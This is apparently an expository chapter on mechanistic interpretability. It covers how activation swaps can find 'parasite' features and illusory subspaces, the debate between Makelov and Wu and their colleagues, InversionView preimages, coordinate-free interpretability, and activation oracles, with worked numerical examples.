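English verbs agree with their subjects in number but not in gender, so both "the man next to the counter" and "the woman next to the counter" take "is". Suppose a language model follows this rule, and one direction in one of its layers controls the verb's number. We then add a neuron to that layer that has the value −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones, with no outgoing weights. The model's output stays the same on every input. An algorithm that uses plural verbs after feminine subjects should therefore fail any test of whether the model implements it.

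To see how it can pass, let (g, n) be the activation, where g is the gender neuron and n is the position along the number direction. The model outputs "are" if n is positive and "is" if n is negative. Both subjects are singular, so "the man" has the activation (−1, −1) and "the woman" has (1, −1). Consider the linear map

φ(g, n) = (g, n − g).

It turns these activations into (−1, 0) and (1, −2). Copying the first coordinate from "the woman" to "the man" gives (1, 0). To convert back, we add the first coordinate to the second, which gives the activation (1, 1), and the model outputs "are". The reverse swap gives the activation (−1, −3), and the model outputs "is". A swap between two subjects of the same gender changes nothing. The map's inverse turns a difference in gender into a difference in number, although no weight in the model connects the two.

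For any linear map, swapping one coordinate has the effect

h′ = h_base + [r · (h_source − h_base)] w,

where r is the direction along which the map reads the difference between the inputs, w is the direction along which it writes the result, and r · w = 1. In the example, r is (1, 0) and w is (1, 1).

Sutter and colleagues prove that a parasite exists whenever one direction separates the inputs by a property, another steers the output, and the separation is clean enough. Suppose g ranges from 0.9 to 1.1 for feminine subjects and from −1.1 to −0.9 for masculine ones, and the map writes λ units of number for each unit of gender. Subjects of different gender differ in g by at least 1.8 and need a shift in number of more than 1, so λ must exceed 0.56. Subjects of the same gender differ in g by at most 0.2 and need a shift of less than 1, so λ must be below 5. Any value in between works. The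 two directions can be perpendicular, and the two properties can be unrelated.

A rotation has less freedom because it reads and writes along the same direction. The best direction lies halfway between gender and number, and it turns a gender difference of 2 into a number shift of only 1, which moves number from −1 to the boundary at 0 but not past it. If the gender neuron had the values −2 and 2, the shift would be 2, and the rotation would succeed too. The researchers prove a version of their theorem for rotations, with the stricter condition that the property separates the inputs by more than the normal range of the steering direction. Using only rotations therefore makes parasites harder to form but doesn't exclude them.

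### Parasites in trained models

Trained models have no such added neuron, but they often have directions that separate inputs by a property irrelevant to the task. Sutter and colleagues tested the nonsensical agreement rule on the language model Pythia-1B, using 400 sentence pairs for training and 50 new pairs for testing. They compared rotations with the slightly more flexible maps described earlier for the carry in addition, which add an invertible linear step on two of the rotated coordinates. In both cases, the swap replaced one coordinate.

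Because many different verbs can follow a subject, the measure was how much a swap raised the odds of the verb form that the rule requires. In Pythia-1B, the more flexible map had a strong effect, larger than the rotation's. In Qwen2-1.5B, it raised the odds about 17-fold at its best layer, compared with about 8-fold for the rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the two maps were about equal, at 12-fold and 13-fold, possibly because rotations can already find parasites in that model. For comparison, swapping the real grammatical-number variable in Pythia-1B raised the odds about 74-fold.

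This parasite is harmless because no one would propose that gender controls verb number. The carry in two-digit addition is a more serious case because a published benchmark treats it as a plausible variable. The more flexible map described earlier found a carry in Llama-3.1-8B where rotations could not, but it also fitted false carries of 1 to 9. Deleting its two directions hardly affected the model's addition, leaving accuracy at 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after deleting random pairs of directions. The pair might therefore matter slightly, but far less than a carry should.

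The researchers also moved randomly chosen prompts to points all over the plane of these two coordinates and recorded how the output changed. For genuine number agreement, singular subjects lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural subjects lay in the region that produces plural ones. In both parasitic cases, the two groups of inputs were well separated, but both lay in a region where the output did not change. The direction separating the inputs was perpendicular to the one separating the outputs.

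In the (g, n) example, "the man" and "the woman" both lie on the "is" side, so copying both coordinates from one to the other doesn't affect the verb. Copying a single mixed coordinate does affect it, even though the plane contains everything in that coordinate. When swapping part of an activation affects the output but swapping the whole doesn't, the partial swap has probably created an activation that no real input produces.

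A plot only works for a variable that fits in a plane, and the deletion test is only possible if the model can do the task. The researchers acknowledge that this test can also mislead, because a model may compensate for what was deleted. They define a parasite as a link between "causally independent" directions, but they give only informal conditions for independence, such as two properties being unrelated in the training data. Gender and verb number meet this condition. Whether the last digits add up to more than 9 is clearly relevant to the answer, so calling the carry a parasite depends on the plots, the false carries and the deletion test.

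### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had described a related problem. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x to its output through three neurons:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 2h₂ + h₃.

The neuron h₃ carries the number. h₁ also varies with x but is disconnected, meaning it has no effect on the output. h₂ could affect the output but is dormant, meaning it is always 0. With x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source, copying h₃ changes the output to 5, as it should. Swapping along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ gives the activation (3, 2, 1), so the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This second swap uses the variation in the disconnected neuron to activate the dormant one.

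The hidden layers of MLPs have plenty of room for this. In GPT-2 Small, each hidden layer has 3,072 neurons but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues used the same name task as the Pythia experiments, with the position of the repeated name as the variable. Wang and colleagues had already found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write this variable to the residual stream and that heads in later layers read it. The MLP in layer 8 contributed very little.

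They used distributed alignment search to find one direction in that MLP and one in the residual stream after layer 8. To test each direction, they removed its disconnected part and repeated the swap with the rest. The table shows how much each swap reduced the difference between the model's scores for the right name and the other name. A value above 100% means that the other name scored higher on average.

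| What the swap replaces | Reduction in preference | Answers that change |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect without the disconnected part, even though that part has no effect of its own. Replacing the whole MLP layer doesn't produce the effect either. The residual stream direction keeps most of its effect in the same test, which fits the earlier account of where the model holds this variable. This direction also has a larger effect than the whole residual stream, so outperforming the whole is not enough to show an illusion.

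The problem may also affect edits to a model's facts. Makelov and colleagues show that swapping activations along one direction is approximately equivalent to a simple change in the layer's weights. An edit could therefore succeed by activating a dormant path in a layer that doesn't store the fact. This would explain why Hase and colleagues (2023) found that such edits work whether or not the edited weights contain the fact.

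### Whether it is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the test to h₃, the neuron that carries the number in the three-neuron example. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), and the part of h₃'s direction that lies along them is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping with this part alone changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. The correct direction loses 80% of its effect, so the test would classify it as an illusion.

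This calculation leaves the remaining part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues instead swap along the subspace it spans, which is equivalent to scaling it back to length 1. Wu and colleagues expect this scaling to increase the loss of effect, but in this network it removes the loss. The swap gives (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 5. With scaling, both the illusory and the correct direction pass, because the output depends on only one direction and the remaining part of either candidate points along it. Without scaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect and the correct one keeps 20%, so neither version of the test can identify the correct direction here. The test is more informative in GPT-2 Small, where the remaining part can point in many directions.

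Wu and colleagues' more general objection is geometric. Real inputs produce activations in only part of activation space, and they see no reason why this part should be perpendicular to the disconnected dimensions. If it isn't, the direction that best describes how a variable changes across inputs will often lie partly in those dimensions, which they regard as an ordinary fact about distributed encodings. The three-neuron network can't settle the question, since rotating its hidden layer would swap the roles of the correct and illusory directions. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that in a transformer the rotation would have to mix separate components, such as an MLP and the residual stream.

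The two groups also disagree about what counts as success. Wu and colleagues treat an interchange-intervention accuracy of at most 4.2% as a failure to find any structure, and report about 85% in their own study of another model. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that one component among several may shift a preference without reversing it. The right name is normally about 33 times as likely as the wrong one, and reducing the logarithm of that ratio by 46.7% would leave it about six times as likely. Three components with effects of this size would be enough to change the answer.

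*Parasite Features* treats the subspace illusion as a special case of a parasite, which joins a direction that separates the inputs to one that steers the output. In general, the first direction need not be disconnected and the second need not be dormant. For example, a model may use a gender direction to choose between "he" and "she" and a number direction to choose between "is" and "are". Looking for disconnected parts would not reveal a parasite that joins these two. Checking for unusual activations might not either, because the swap may produce an activation that occurs naturally for other inputs.

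### Matching the claim to the evidence

The dispute is partly about what a successful swap is meant to show. If the claim is only that changing this part of the activation changes the answer, parasites and illusions support it too. They are a problem for the stronger claim that the network uses the variable when no one intervenes. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* says researchers should specify the quantity they want to know, the interventions they allow, and the explanations their evidence can't distinguish. Its example is a model's refusal to answer harmful requests.

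| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim that needs more |
|---|---|---|
| Activations in a layer predict refusal | Refusal is decodable from this layer | This layer represents or computes refusal |
| Changing those activations changes the rate of refusal | Interventions here affect refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or it also works on new jailbreaks |
| For one successful jailbreak, a certain change would have caused refusal | The change works for this prompt | The change works for other prompts |

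The same reasoning applies to other tools. If removing a circuit (a set of connected components) changes a model's behaviour, that shows the effect of the removal on the tested prompts, but it does not rule out another circuit that could account for the behaviour. A description of a sparse autoencoder's entry may predict when the entry is active without revealing its causal role. According to the paper, such descriptions can score well even on random structure.

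### Transfer to new inputs

Testing a map on inputs unlike those used to fit it can show that it learned the examples instead of the variable, as with the failure on new names described earlier. But a parasite can pass this test. Sutter and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences such as "The movie was excellent and pleasant. Overall, the sentiment is", where the noun referred to either food or entertainment. They trained a map to make the noun's category control the sentiment, although only the adjectives should matter. On 400 test pairs whose nouns and adjectives were all new, swapping between categories still made the target sentiment about 37 times more likely relative to the other.

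This is unsurprising if the model has two general directions, one that separates food from entertainment and one that affects sentiment. Both would work for new words, so their combination would too. Testing on new words can show whether each direction generalises, but not whether the network itself connects them.

A better test uses inputs on which the competing explanations disagree. A direction that only distinguishes small sums of the last digits from large ones would still separate most additions that carry from those that don't, so comparing sums of 9 with sums of 10 would be more revealing. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* similarly argues that if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no analysis of those data can establish that a model represents them separately.

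Failed transfer shows that the claim doesn't hold for the new inputs, but the network may still use the variable on the original inputs and solve the new ones in another way. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by stating in advance which inputs a claim covers.

### The complexity of the map

We can also check how complex a map has to be to reach its accuracy, as description length does for probes. This comparison was informative in the experiments with untrained networks because the most flexible maps succeeded before the network had learned anything. Parasites are an example of why counting parameters can be misleading. Sutter and colleagues describe their map as only marginally more expressive than a rotation, since it adds a linear step on two coordinates. However, the effect of swapping one coordinate depends only on the reading direction r and the writing direction w. Any two directions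 lie in a plane, so an arbitrary linear map on that plane can produce every pair with r · w = 1. For this kind of swap, the small extra step therefore gives the map all the freedom of a general linear map.

Going back to rotations would exclude parasites, but it would also exclude some correct descriptions of features in superposition, because a real feature can have different reading and writing directions too. In the earlier example, a network stored "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1). A swap that changes "cat" without disturbing "happy" has to read along (1, −1) and write along (1, 0), which no rotation can do.

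An alternative is to test the same class of maps on a hypothesis that we know to be false, as control tasks do for probes. The false carries serve this purpose, and each reached at least 96.6% accuracy, so the real carry can't have beaten any of them by more than 3.4 percentage points. Its high accuracy is therefore very weak evidence that the model uses a carry.

However, the comparison does not show that the model lacks a carry. If the model had one, the carry's direction would separate the same inputs, and a flexible map could still connect that direction to the wrong output. Researchers need a different kind of evidence to tell a true hypothesis from a false one when both fit.

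### What later layers do with an activation

The weights can help separate a real encoding from an artefact because they determine what happens to an activation next. Analysing one layer's activations alone tends to find features of the activations, which may differ from features of the model. For example, a small network can compute the absolute value of x by adding the outputs of two neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). If x = 0.5, the activation is (0.5, 0), and if x = −0.5, it is (0, 0.5).

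The difference between the two neurons' activations is x, so a linear probe can read the sign of x perfectly. If x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the direction of this difference also contains 80% of the variance in the activations, which makes it the first principal component. But the output weights are (1, 1), so the network discards the difference and uses only the sum. A researcher who looked only at the activations could reasonably report the sign of x as the layer's main feature.

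Activations also may not show how a network divides up its features. Suppose a layer represents red and blue squares and circles by adding one vector for the colour and one for the shape, all of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. For a red square, a dictionary with separate entries for colours and shapes needs two weights of 1, while a dictionary with an entry for "red square" needs one weight of 1.41. The usual sparse autoencoder penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights, is therefore lower for the second dictionary. But the next layer might read colour and shape separately, or have one neuron for each combination. The first layer's activations are the same in both cases, so no method that examines only those activations can determine which features the model uses.

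Either dictionary works for some purposes, such as detecting red squares. The choice between them matters for claims about how the model computes its output or what would happen if we changed one feature.

In the name task, Makelov and colleagues learned one direction from the model's outputs and calculated another from the later attention heads that choose which name to copy. The calculated direction is the one in the residual stream that most strongly shifts those heads' attention from one name to the other. Swapping activations along it reduced the preference for the right name by 111.5% and changed 45.1% of the answers. They found this direction without searching for one that produces the desired output, so the result is good evidence that the model's own components read the variable from that direction.

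This check requires knowing which later components matter, and here earlier research had already identified them. Without that knowledge, a researcher would have to consider every component that reads from the residual stream. The check can show that later layers read a direction, but not that they use it for the task being studied. For example, they may use the gender direction to choose pronouns but not verb number.

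Some dictionary methods take more of the network into account by training on several layers at once or on the dictionary's effect on the network's output. A dictionary trained on several layers can still learn structure that the network ignores, because that structure can pass unchanged from one layer to the next.

### Which changes of coordinates preserve causal meaning

A quantity is identifiable if the available evidence determines it, apart from differences that don't matter for the question. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* illustrates this with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. We can't tell them apart by looking at them or weighing them, but we can with a magnet. Similarly, what we can identify in a network depends on which inputs and interventions we use.

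The paper describes sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of inputs that differ in an unknown number of concepts. If their assumptions hold, these autoencoders provably recover whatever varies in the data, up to the order and scale of the coordinates. If every change in sentiment comes with a change in topic, they recover the combination rather than either concept alone. The guarantee is useful because researchers know what the result means when the assumptions hold, but they still have to check the assumptions.

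When a concept occupies a block of several coordinates, two methods might find the same block but describe its interior differently. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) prove that any invertible change within a block, linear or not, preserves the causal meaning of interventions on the whole block. Reordering the coordinates also preserves it, as long as we keep track of which ones belong to which concept. These changes form the largest class that preserves every causal abstraction built on the blocks.

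Mixing two blocks can break the abstraction. The paper's example is equivalent to the earlier map from (p, y) to (p, py), where each variable is 1 or −1. If p and y are the original blocks, an intervention can set y to 1. In the new coordinates, the same intervention sets the second coordinate equal to the first instead of to a fixed value, and we need both coordinates to work out y. The theorem also gives no guarantee for the parasitic map from (g, n) to (g, n − g), which mixes gender with number.

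However, the result assumes that the blocks are already known. If we had started with p and q = py as the blocks, the change back to (p, y) would break the abstraction instead. We therefore can't use the theorem to decide whether the network's variables are p and y or p and q. The guarantee also covers all abstractions at once, so a map that mixes blocks may still preserve a particular one. For example, if a concept is whether the first two of four bits differ, flipping both of them whenever the third bit is 1 mixes the blocks but leaves the concept unchanged.

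Zaghw and colleagues illustrate the theorem with autoencoders trained on artificial data. They changed one concept in a reference model, transferred the edited block to independently trained models, and compared each result with the data point that the change should produce. The error was 0.009 to 0.012 of the data's variation, compared with about 0.008 when the same models reconstructed their inputs. But of the ten further models, they used only the four that reconstructed the data accurately, and the models' structure matched the process that generated the data. They also used labelled examples to match blocks with concepts. The experiment shows that an edit can still work after a change of coordinates, but it doesn't show how to find the blocks in a language model.

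*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* tests only whether two models use the same algorithm, so it doesn't need to name their variables. It makes altered copies of each model by changing components that don't affect the task, then checks whether a copy's activations are more similar to those of its original or to those of the other model. The score is near 1 if the other model is as close as the original about half the time, and 0 if the original is always closer.

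The paper tested this on 600 small transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The models used six known algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting. Pairs of models with the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 for pairs with different sorting algorithms and 0.01 for pairs that matched a sorting model with a counting model. On the name task, the average was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. Earlier research had also found that the two families use different circuits.

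This comparison requires no hypothesis about the algorithm, but it measures similarity by how well a linear map can turn one model's activations into the other's. If two models used the same algorithm, but one gave each symbol its own subspace and the other used an onion encoding, their similarity score would probably be low because no linear map connects the two encodings.

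## Defining an activation's content by the inputs it does not distinguish

*InversionView* (Huang, Panwar and colleagues, 2024) defines an activation's content as whatever the inputs that produce it have in common. The set of those inputs is called the activation's preimage. If all sentences with John as the subject, and no others, produced the same activation, its content would be "the subject is John", whatever numbers it consisted of. The methods discussed so far instead look for a feature in a particular form, such as a direction, a subspace or a coordinate of an alignment map.

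Suppose again that a and b are each +1 or −1, and that a layer has one neuron, h = a + b. The activation 2 comes only from (1, 1), so its content is "both are positive". The activation 0 comes from both (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so its content is "the signs differ". We didn't have to choose a feature in advance, and the kind of content can vary from input to input.

An invertible change of coordinates doesn't affect an activation's preimage, the set of inputs that produce it. If f gives the activation for each input and g is invertible, then g(f(x)) = g(f(x′)) exactly when f(x) = f(x′). For example, cubing the activation values 2, 0 and −2 gives 8, 0 and −8, but the same inputs still share an activation. The definition therefore works equally well for directions, circles and onion encodings.

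This definition is useless for an injective layer, trained or untrained, because each activation's preimage contains only one input, so the activation's content is the entire input. For example, if a and b are bits and h = a + 2b, all four inputs have different activations. Transformers almost never map two prompts to the same activation, so we cannot use exact preimages to tell how one layer of a transformer differs from another.

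### What survives every change of coordinates

*Coordinate-Free Interpretability Theory*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, explores what we could still learn about a network if we allowed an arbitrary invertible change of coordinates at every layer. Let layer i compute xᵢ₊₁ = fᵢ(xᵢ). We can replace xᵢ with xᵢ′ = g(xᵢ) if we also change the functions on either side:

fᵢ₋₁′(x) = g(fᵢ₋₁(x)), and fᵢ′(x′) = fᵢ(g⁻¹(x′)).

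The network's output is the same in either set of coordinates. The post proposes that an interpretability method should also assign the same structure the same meaning in both.

Smooth, invertible changes of coordinates preserve low-dimensional summaries. Suppose two neighbouring layers have 512 neurons each, but 22 numbers calculated from the first activation are enough to determine the second. No such change of coordinates can alter the number 22. We can find such a summary by examining the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how each entry of the output responds to a small change in each entry of the input. Its rank is the number of independent directions in which the output can move. The post argues that, near any one point, this rank is the only thing these coordinate changes preserve.

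More can survive a change of coordinates when we consider the whole space. For example, a function on five values might send three of them to one output and two to another. Relabeling the values doesn't change the group sizes, so it can't turn this function into one with groups of 4 and 1. When the values are continuous and the changes of coordinates are smooth, the sizes no longer matter, but the shape of each group does. The inputs that produce a given output may form a line, a circle or two separate pieces.

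The groups of inputs that a layer maps to the same activation are preimages. The post allows us to relabel the inputs too, which leaves only the groups' sizes or shapes. If a layer is injective, every group has size 1, so the sizes don't distinguish it from other injective layers. Huang and colleagues keep the inputs as readable text, so they can also see which inputs are in each group.

Under this definition, we would learn nothing about the network by finding sparsity, because we can always choose coordinates in which each layer's function is sparse. The post describes the loss of sparsity as serious. It includes a guess that low-dimensional summaries would account for a bit less than half of interpretability and that shapes would add a small amount, but it gives no evidence for these proportions.

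Even a low-dimensional summary depends on the choice of coordinates if it is only approximate. Suppose a layer passes on two quantities, one at full strength and the other at a thousandth of that. The first quantity alone might count as a good enough summary. But if we multiply the second coordinate of the next activation by 1,000, which is an invertible change, both quantities are at full strength and a good summary needs both.

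The post concludes that we must restrict which changes of coordinates are allowed, and considers the data, the initial weights and the training process as possible reasons to prefer some coordinates. It favours excluding coordinate systems that would change completely after a small change to the weights. In the comments, one reader objected that the architecture already provides a preference, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately. The reply was that ReLU can single out one set of axes among all rotations, but this is not enough once non-linear coordinates are allowed. Another reader proposed using the average size of the activations, but only rotations leave the proposed quantities unchanged.

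A later commenter suggested allowing only changes that keep the functions in the form of a neural network. According to the commenter, a ReLU network's behaviour would then determine its weights, apart from the order and scale of its neurons, except in a set of special cases of measure zero. This would make individual neurons the natural units again. But the commenter warned that training may push real networks close to these special cases, since many networks still work without a large share of their weights. The results also don't cover networks that behave only approximately alike.

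### Why a tolerance needs a distance

Another way to make preimages useful is to include inputs with nearly the same activation. This also seems more realistic, because later layers may not be able to use tiny differences. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), language models reconstructed inputs almost perfectly from all of a layer's activations, scoring over 95 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures how many word sequences two texts share. Reconstructions from a single activation scored much lower, although in theory one activation at the end of a prompt is enough to identify the prompt.

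But "nearly the same" requires a distance, and invertible maps can change distances. Suppose one layer stores a count n from 1 to 9 as h = n, and another stores it as h = n²/10. Both layers contain the same information. The table shows which counts have activations within 1 of a given count's activation.

| Count | Counts within 1 if h = n | Counts within 1 if h = n²/10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
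| 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 5 | 4, 5, 6 | 4, 5 |
| 8 | 7, 8, 9 | 8 |

We would conclude that the first layer stores every count to within one, while the second stores large counts exactly and small ones roughly. Changing the tolerance for the first layer would not reproduce the second layer's pattern. Choosing a distance means assuming that equal distances in activation space matter equally to the network.

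### How InversionView works

Huang and colleagues choose a distance D and a threshold ε, and define the preimage of an activation z as all inputs x for which D(f(x), z) ≤ ε. For two of their case studies, D is the length of the difference between the activations divided by the length of z. For the other two, it is the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. There are far too many possible inputs to check them all, so the researchers train a second language model, the decoder, to propose candidates:

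1. Run the network on many inputs, recording activations from the components of interest.
2. Train the decoder to reproduce each input, one token at a time, from one of its activations.
3. Give the decoder the activation to be interpreted and sample many inputs. Random noise and a higher sampling temperature make the samples more varied.
4. Run the original network on every sample and measure how far its activation is from z.
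5. Compare the samples inside the threshold with those outside it, and look for a property that all the inside ones share.

The fourth step prevents the decoder from adding inputs that don't belong in the preimage. But the decoder can still miss inputs that do belong, which would make the activation seem to contain more information than it does. If it only proposed sentences about John's holidays, for example, we might think the activation encoded holidays. The researchers tested for this on three-digit addition, where they could check all 810,000 problems. For each of eight activations, the decoder gave every problem inside the threshold a reasonable chance of being sampled. For larger sets of inputs, the researchers recommend writing counterexamples by hand and checking that these fall outside the threshold.

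### Counting letters and adding numbers

Huang and colleagues studied, among other networks, a small two-layer transformer that counts how often a given letter occurs in a string, with 99.5% accuracy. For a string with three g's, they first examined the activation at the target letter just before the first layer's MLP. All the inputs in its preimage had g as the target letter, but some contained four g's. After the MLP, inputs with four g's were well outside the threshold, so the MLP had made the count more precise. In the second layer, at the position where the network answers, the preimage included inputs with other target letters, provided those letters also occurred three times, so the network had kept the count but largely discarded which letter it had counted.

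This suggested that one attention head collects the count and a second moves it to the final position. To test this, the researchers changed one letter in the input and copied the heads' outputs from the changed run into the original run. Copying either head's output accounted for the whole effect on the answer, and copying both added almost nothing more, as we would expect if the second head gets the count from the first. Copying a head's entire output assumes nothing about how it encodes the count, because the researchers isolate the feature by changing the input.

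But the test could show only what matters when a single letter changes. With inputs that also differed in length, information about position had its own effect. Longer strings tend to have higher counts, and the network uses this correlation as a rough guide alongside the precise count.

The network for adding three-digit numbers was 98% accurate. When it predicts the first digit of the answer, three attention heads in the first layer collect the hundreds digits and a fourth collects the tens digits. None of the network's components consistently provides the carry from the ones digits. This carry affects the first digit only when the tens digits add up to 9, as in 147 + 356, where the carry from 7 + 6 raises the sum of the tens from 9 to 10. All the network's mistakes were on problems of this kind. These problems make up about a tenth of all problems, and the network still solved 80% of them,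 so it gets some information about the ones digits in another way.

The researchers also found an unexpected encoding in the preimages. Some activations encoded the two tens digits separately, except when the digits added up to 9. Then the preimage could contain 7 and 2, 6 and 3, or 5 and 4, so the activation encoded only their sum. A researcher using a probe would have had to think of testing for both the separate digits and their sum. In copying experiments for each digit of the answer, no component outside the proposed routes accounted for more than 5.92% of the total effect.

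### Names and facts in GPT-2

Huang and colleagues also applied the method to the name task in GPT-2 Small, for which Wang and colleagues had described the roles of 26 attention heads. The preimages supported these descriptions for 23 heads. For two others, the preimages indicated that the head copies the repeated name, whereas Wang and colleagues had suggested that it copies the name's position. The last head seemed to contain almost no information. Huang and colleagues suggest that it may detect that a sentence has two names, one of them repeated. Nearly all the decoder's samples had this pattern, so the preimage could not have shown whether the head detects it. The content we attribute to an activation therefore depends on which inputs we compare, as well as on the distance.

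In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, they examined 25 heads involved in recalling facts. One preimage consisted of subjects related to Canada and included "U of York" but not "University of York", which is in England. When asked where "U of York" is, the model ranked Toronto second among possible next words, so the preimage had revealed a mistake in the model's knowledge.

The evidence was weaker for this model. Only 36% of the decoder's samples fell within a threshold of 0.1, compared with 89% for addition, so the researchers raised the threshold to 0.25 to get enough samples. They couldn't tell whether few similar inputs existed or the decoder had failed to find them. They present these results as a test of the method on a larger model, not a full account of how that model recalls facts.

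Reading samples takes time, so they also asked the language model Claude 3 Opus to describe the preimages for addition. It identified the main information in almost all cases, but added some spurious patterns and sometimes claimed that a pattern always held when a sample contradicted it. Such errors are serious here because a property belongs to the content only if every input in the preimage has it.

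### Choosing the threshold and the distance

For a fixed distance metric, raising the threshold can only add inputs to the preimage. Any property shared by all inputs in the larger set is also shared by all those in the smaller one, so conclusions at different thresholds can differ in detail but can't contradict each other. For one head's activation on 550 + 737, inputs at a distance of less than 0.009 all had 5 and 7 as their hundreds digits, in that order. At 0.009, inputs with the two digits reversed appeared. At 0.073, the 5 was the only digit all the inputs still shared.

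A threshold can also prevent false discoveries. In the addition network, no two activations at the plus sign were more than 0.0184 apart, so a threshold of 0.1 includes every possible input and the activation has no content. Replacing the activation with its average had a negligible effect on the network's output. Without a threshold, the activation might seem to encode the first two digits, because the inputs with the closest activations had those digits in common.

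However, small differences aren't always unimportant. Consider an onion encoding of four symbols,

h = x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.16x₃ + 0.064x₄,

where each symbol's vector has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others. Replacing the third symbol with a new one changes the activation by 21% of its length, but replacing the fourth changes it by only 8%. With a threshold of 0.1, we would conclude that the activation contains the first three symbols and not the fourth, even if the network goes on to output all four. Large differences can also be unimportant. In the earlier network for absolute values, (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) are far apart, but the next layer treats them identically.

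Huang and colleagues acknowledge that treating every dimension equally may not be the best choice. They also adjust the threshold for each case until they can read a coherent concept from the preimage, which risks biasing the results towards tidy interpretations. The copying experiments reduce this risk, because a concept that came only from the choice of threshold would be unlikely to predict their results.

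The choice of distance can matter even without any stretching. If we store a count as h = 5, its neighbours 4 and 6 are 1/5 = 0.2 away, outside a threshold of 0.1. If we add 20 to every activation, which the next layer can easily undo, that distance falls to 1/25 = 0.04 and the preimage includes every count from 3 to 7. Cosine distance ignores length, so it can't detect a count stored as the length of a vector. In the name task, the two kinds of distance led to the same interpretations only after the researchers raised the threshold for the first kind from 0.1 to 0.4.

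### Preimages inside subspaces

An activation in a language model usually holds many pieces of information at once, which creates two further problems for preimages. If the pieces are equally prominent, an input has to match all of them to be close, and few inputs do. If one piece is much larger, it mostly determines which inputs are close, and differences in the others barely count. Suppose the part of an activation that encodes the topic has length 10, and a perpendicular part that encodes the current word has length 1. Replacing the word's part with a vector of the same length, perpendicular to both parts, gives a new activation whose cosine similarity with the original is 100/101, or about 0.99. The preimage would therefore include inputs with any current word, even though a later attention head might use only the word's part.

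*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) therefore divides activation space into perpendicular subspaces and finds preimages within each. The method learns a rotation and splits the rotated coordinates into blocks. It trains the rotation to bring each activation as close as possible to its nearest neighbour within each block. If a block holds only the previous word, for example, any two inputs with the same previous word will be close together in it. If the block also held the topic, inputs would have to share both to be close. During training, the method regularly measures how much information the blocks share and merges pairs that share too much, until no such pair is left.

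To find preimages without a decoder, they searched about a million stored activations for those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.85 to the activation being studied. They examined an activation at the word "a" in the fifth layer of GPT-2 Small. In one block, the preimage consisted of inputs with the same current word, and in another, of inputs where the previous word was "under". In a third, the inputs were at similar positions in the text, around 118, and in a fourth, they were all about licences or permission. Most blocks held the same kind of information for other inputs too, but two of the eleven had no clear interpretation.

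They then swapped one block at a time and measured how strongly the effect on the output was concentrated in a few blocks. A score of 0 means that all blocks matter equally, and a score near 1 means that a single block accounts for the effect. Their method averaged 0.71 over five tests, compared with 0.56 for blocks based on groups of sparse autoencoder features and 0.21 for random rotations. Parasites and illusory directions are less of a concern here than in a search for effective swaps, because the method never uses the network's output to choose the blocks.

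In a test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the prompt claimed that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and then asked for the field of his prize. The model could either repeat "Literature" from the prompt or answer "Physics" from memory. Swapping one block stopped the model from answering from memory but hardly affected copying from the prompt, while swapping another block had the opposite effect.

These results depend on stronger assumptions about encoding than the original definition does. Huang and Hahn acknowledge that using cosine similarity relies on the linear representation hypothesis, and they cite the onion encoding as a case where it may fail. They also assume that different kinds of information occupy perpendicular subspaces, which isn't true of the positions in an onion encoding.

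## Describing activations in natural language

To find an activation's content with InversionView, a researcher has to read many inputs and work out what they have in common. A more direct approach is to train a language model to describe the content. The researcher then doesn't have to choose a direction, a subspace or a distance, because the model learns to interpret activations during training, and it could in principle learn encodings that linear tools miss. But language models can write fluently about any subject, so a convincing description may come from the activation, from a guess at the original text, or from what the describing model learned elsewhere.

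### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that takes activations as part of its input and answers questions about them. It usually starts as a copy of the target, the model under study. The researcher inserts the target's activations at placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt and follows them with a question such as "What language is this text in?"

The standard training data, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes it, has three parts:

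- Questions about conversations. An early instruction might make the assistant talk about quantum paradoxes, for example, and the oracle has to describe the assistant's behaviour from activations.
- Yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a text is positive in tone.
- Text prediction, in which the oracle has to produce the tokens that came before or after the activations.

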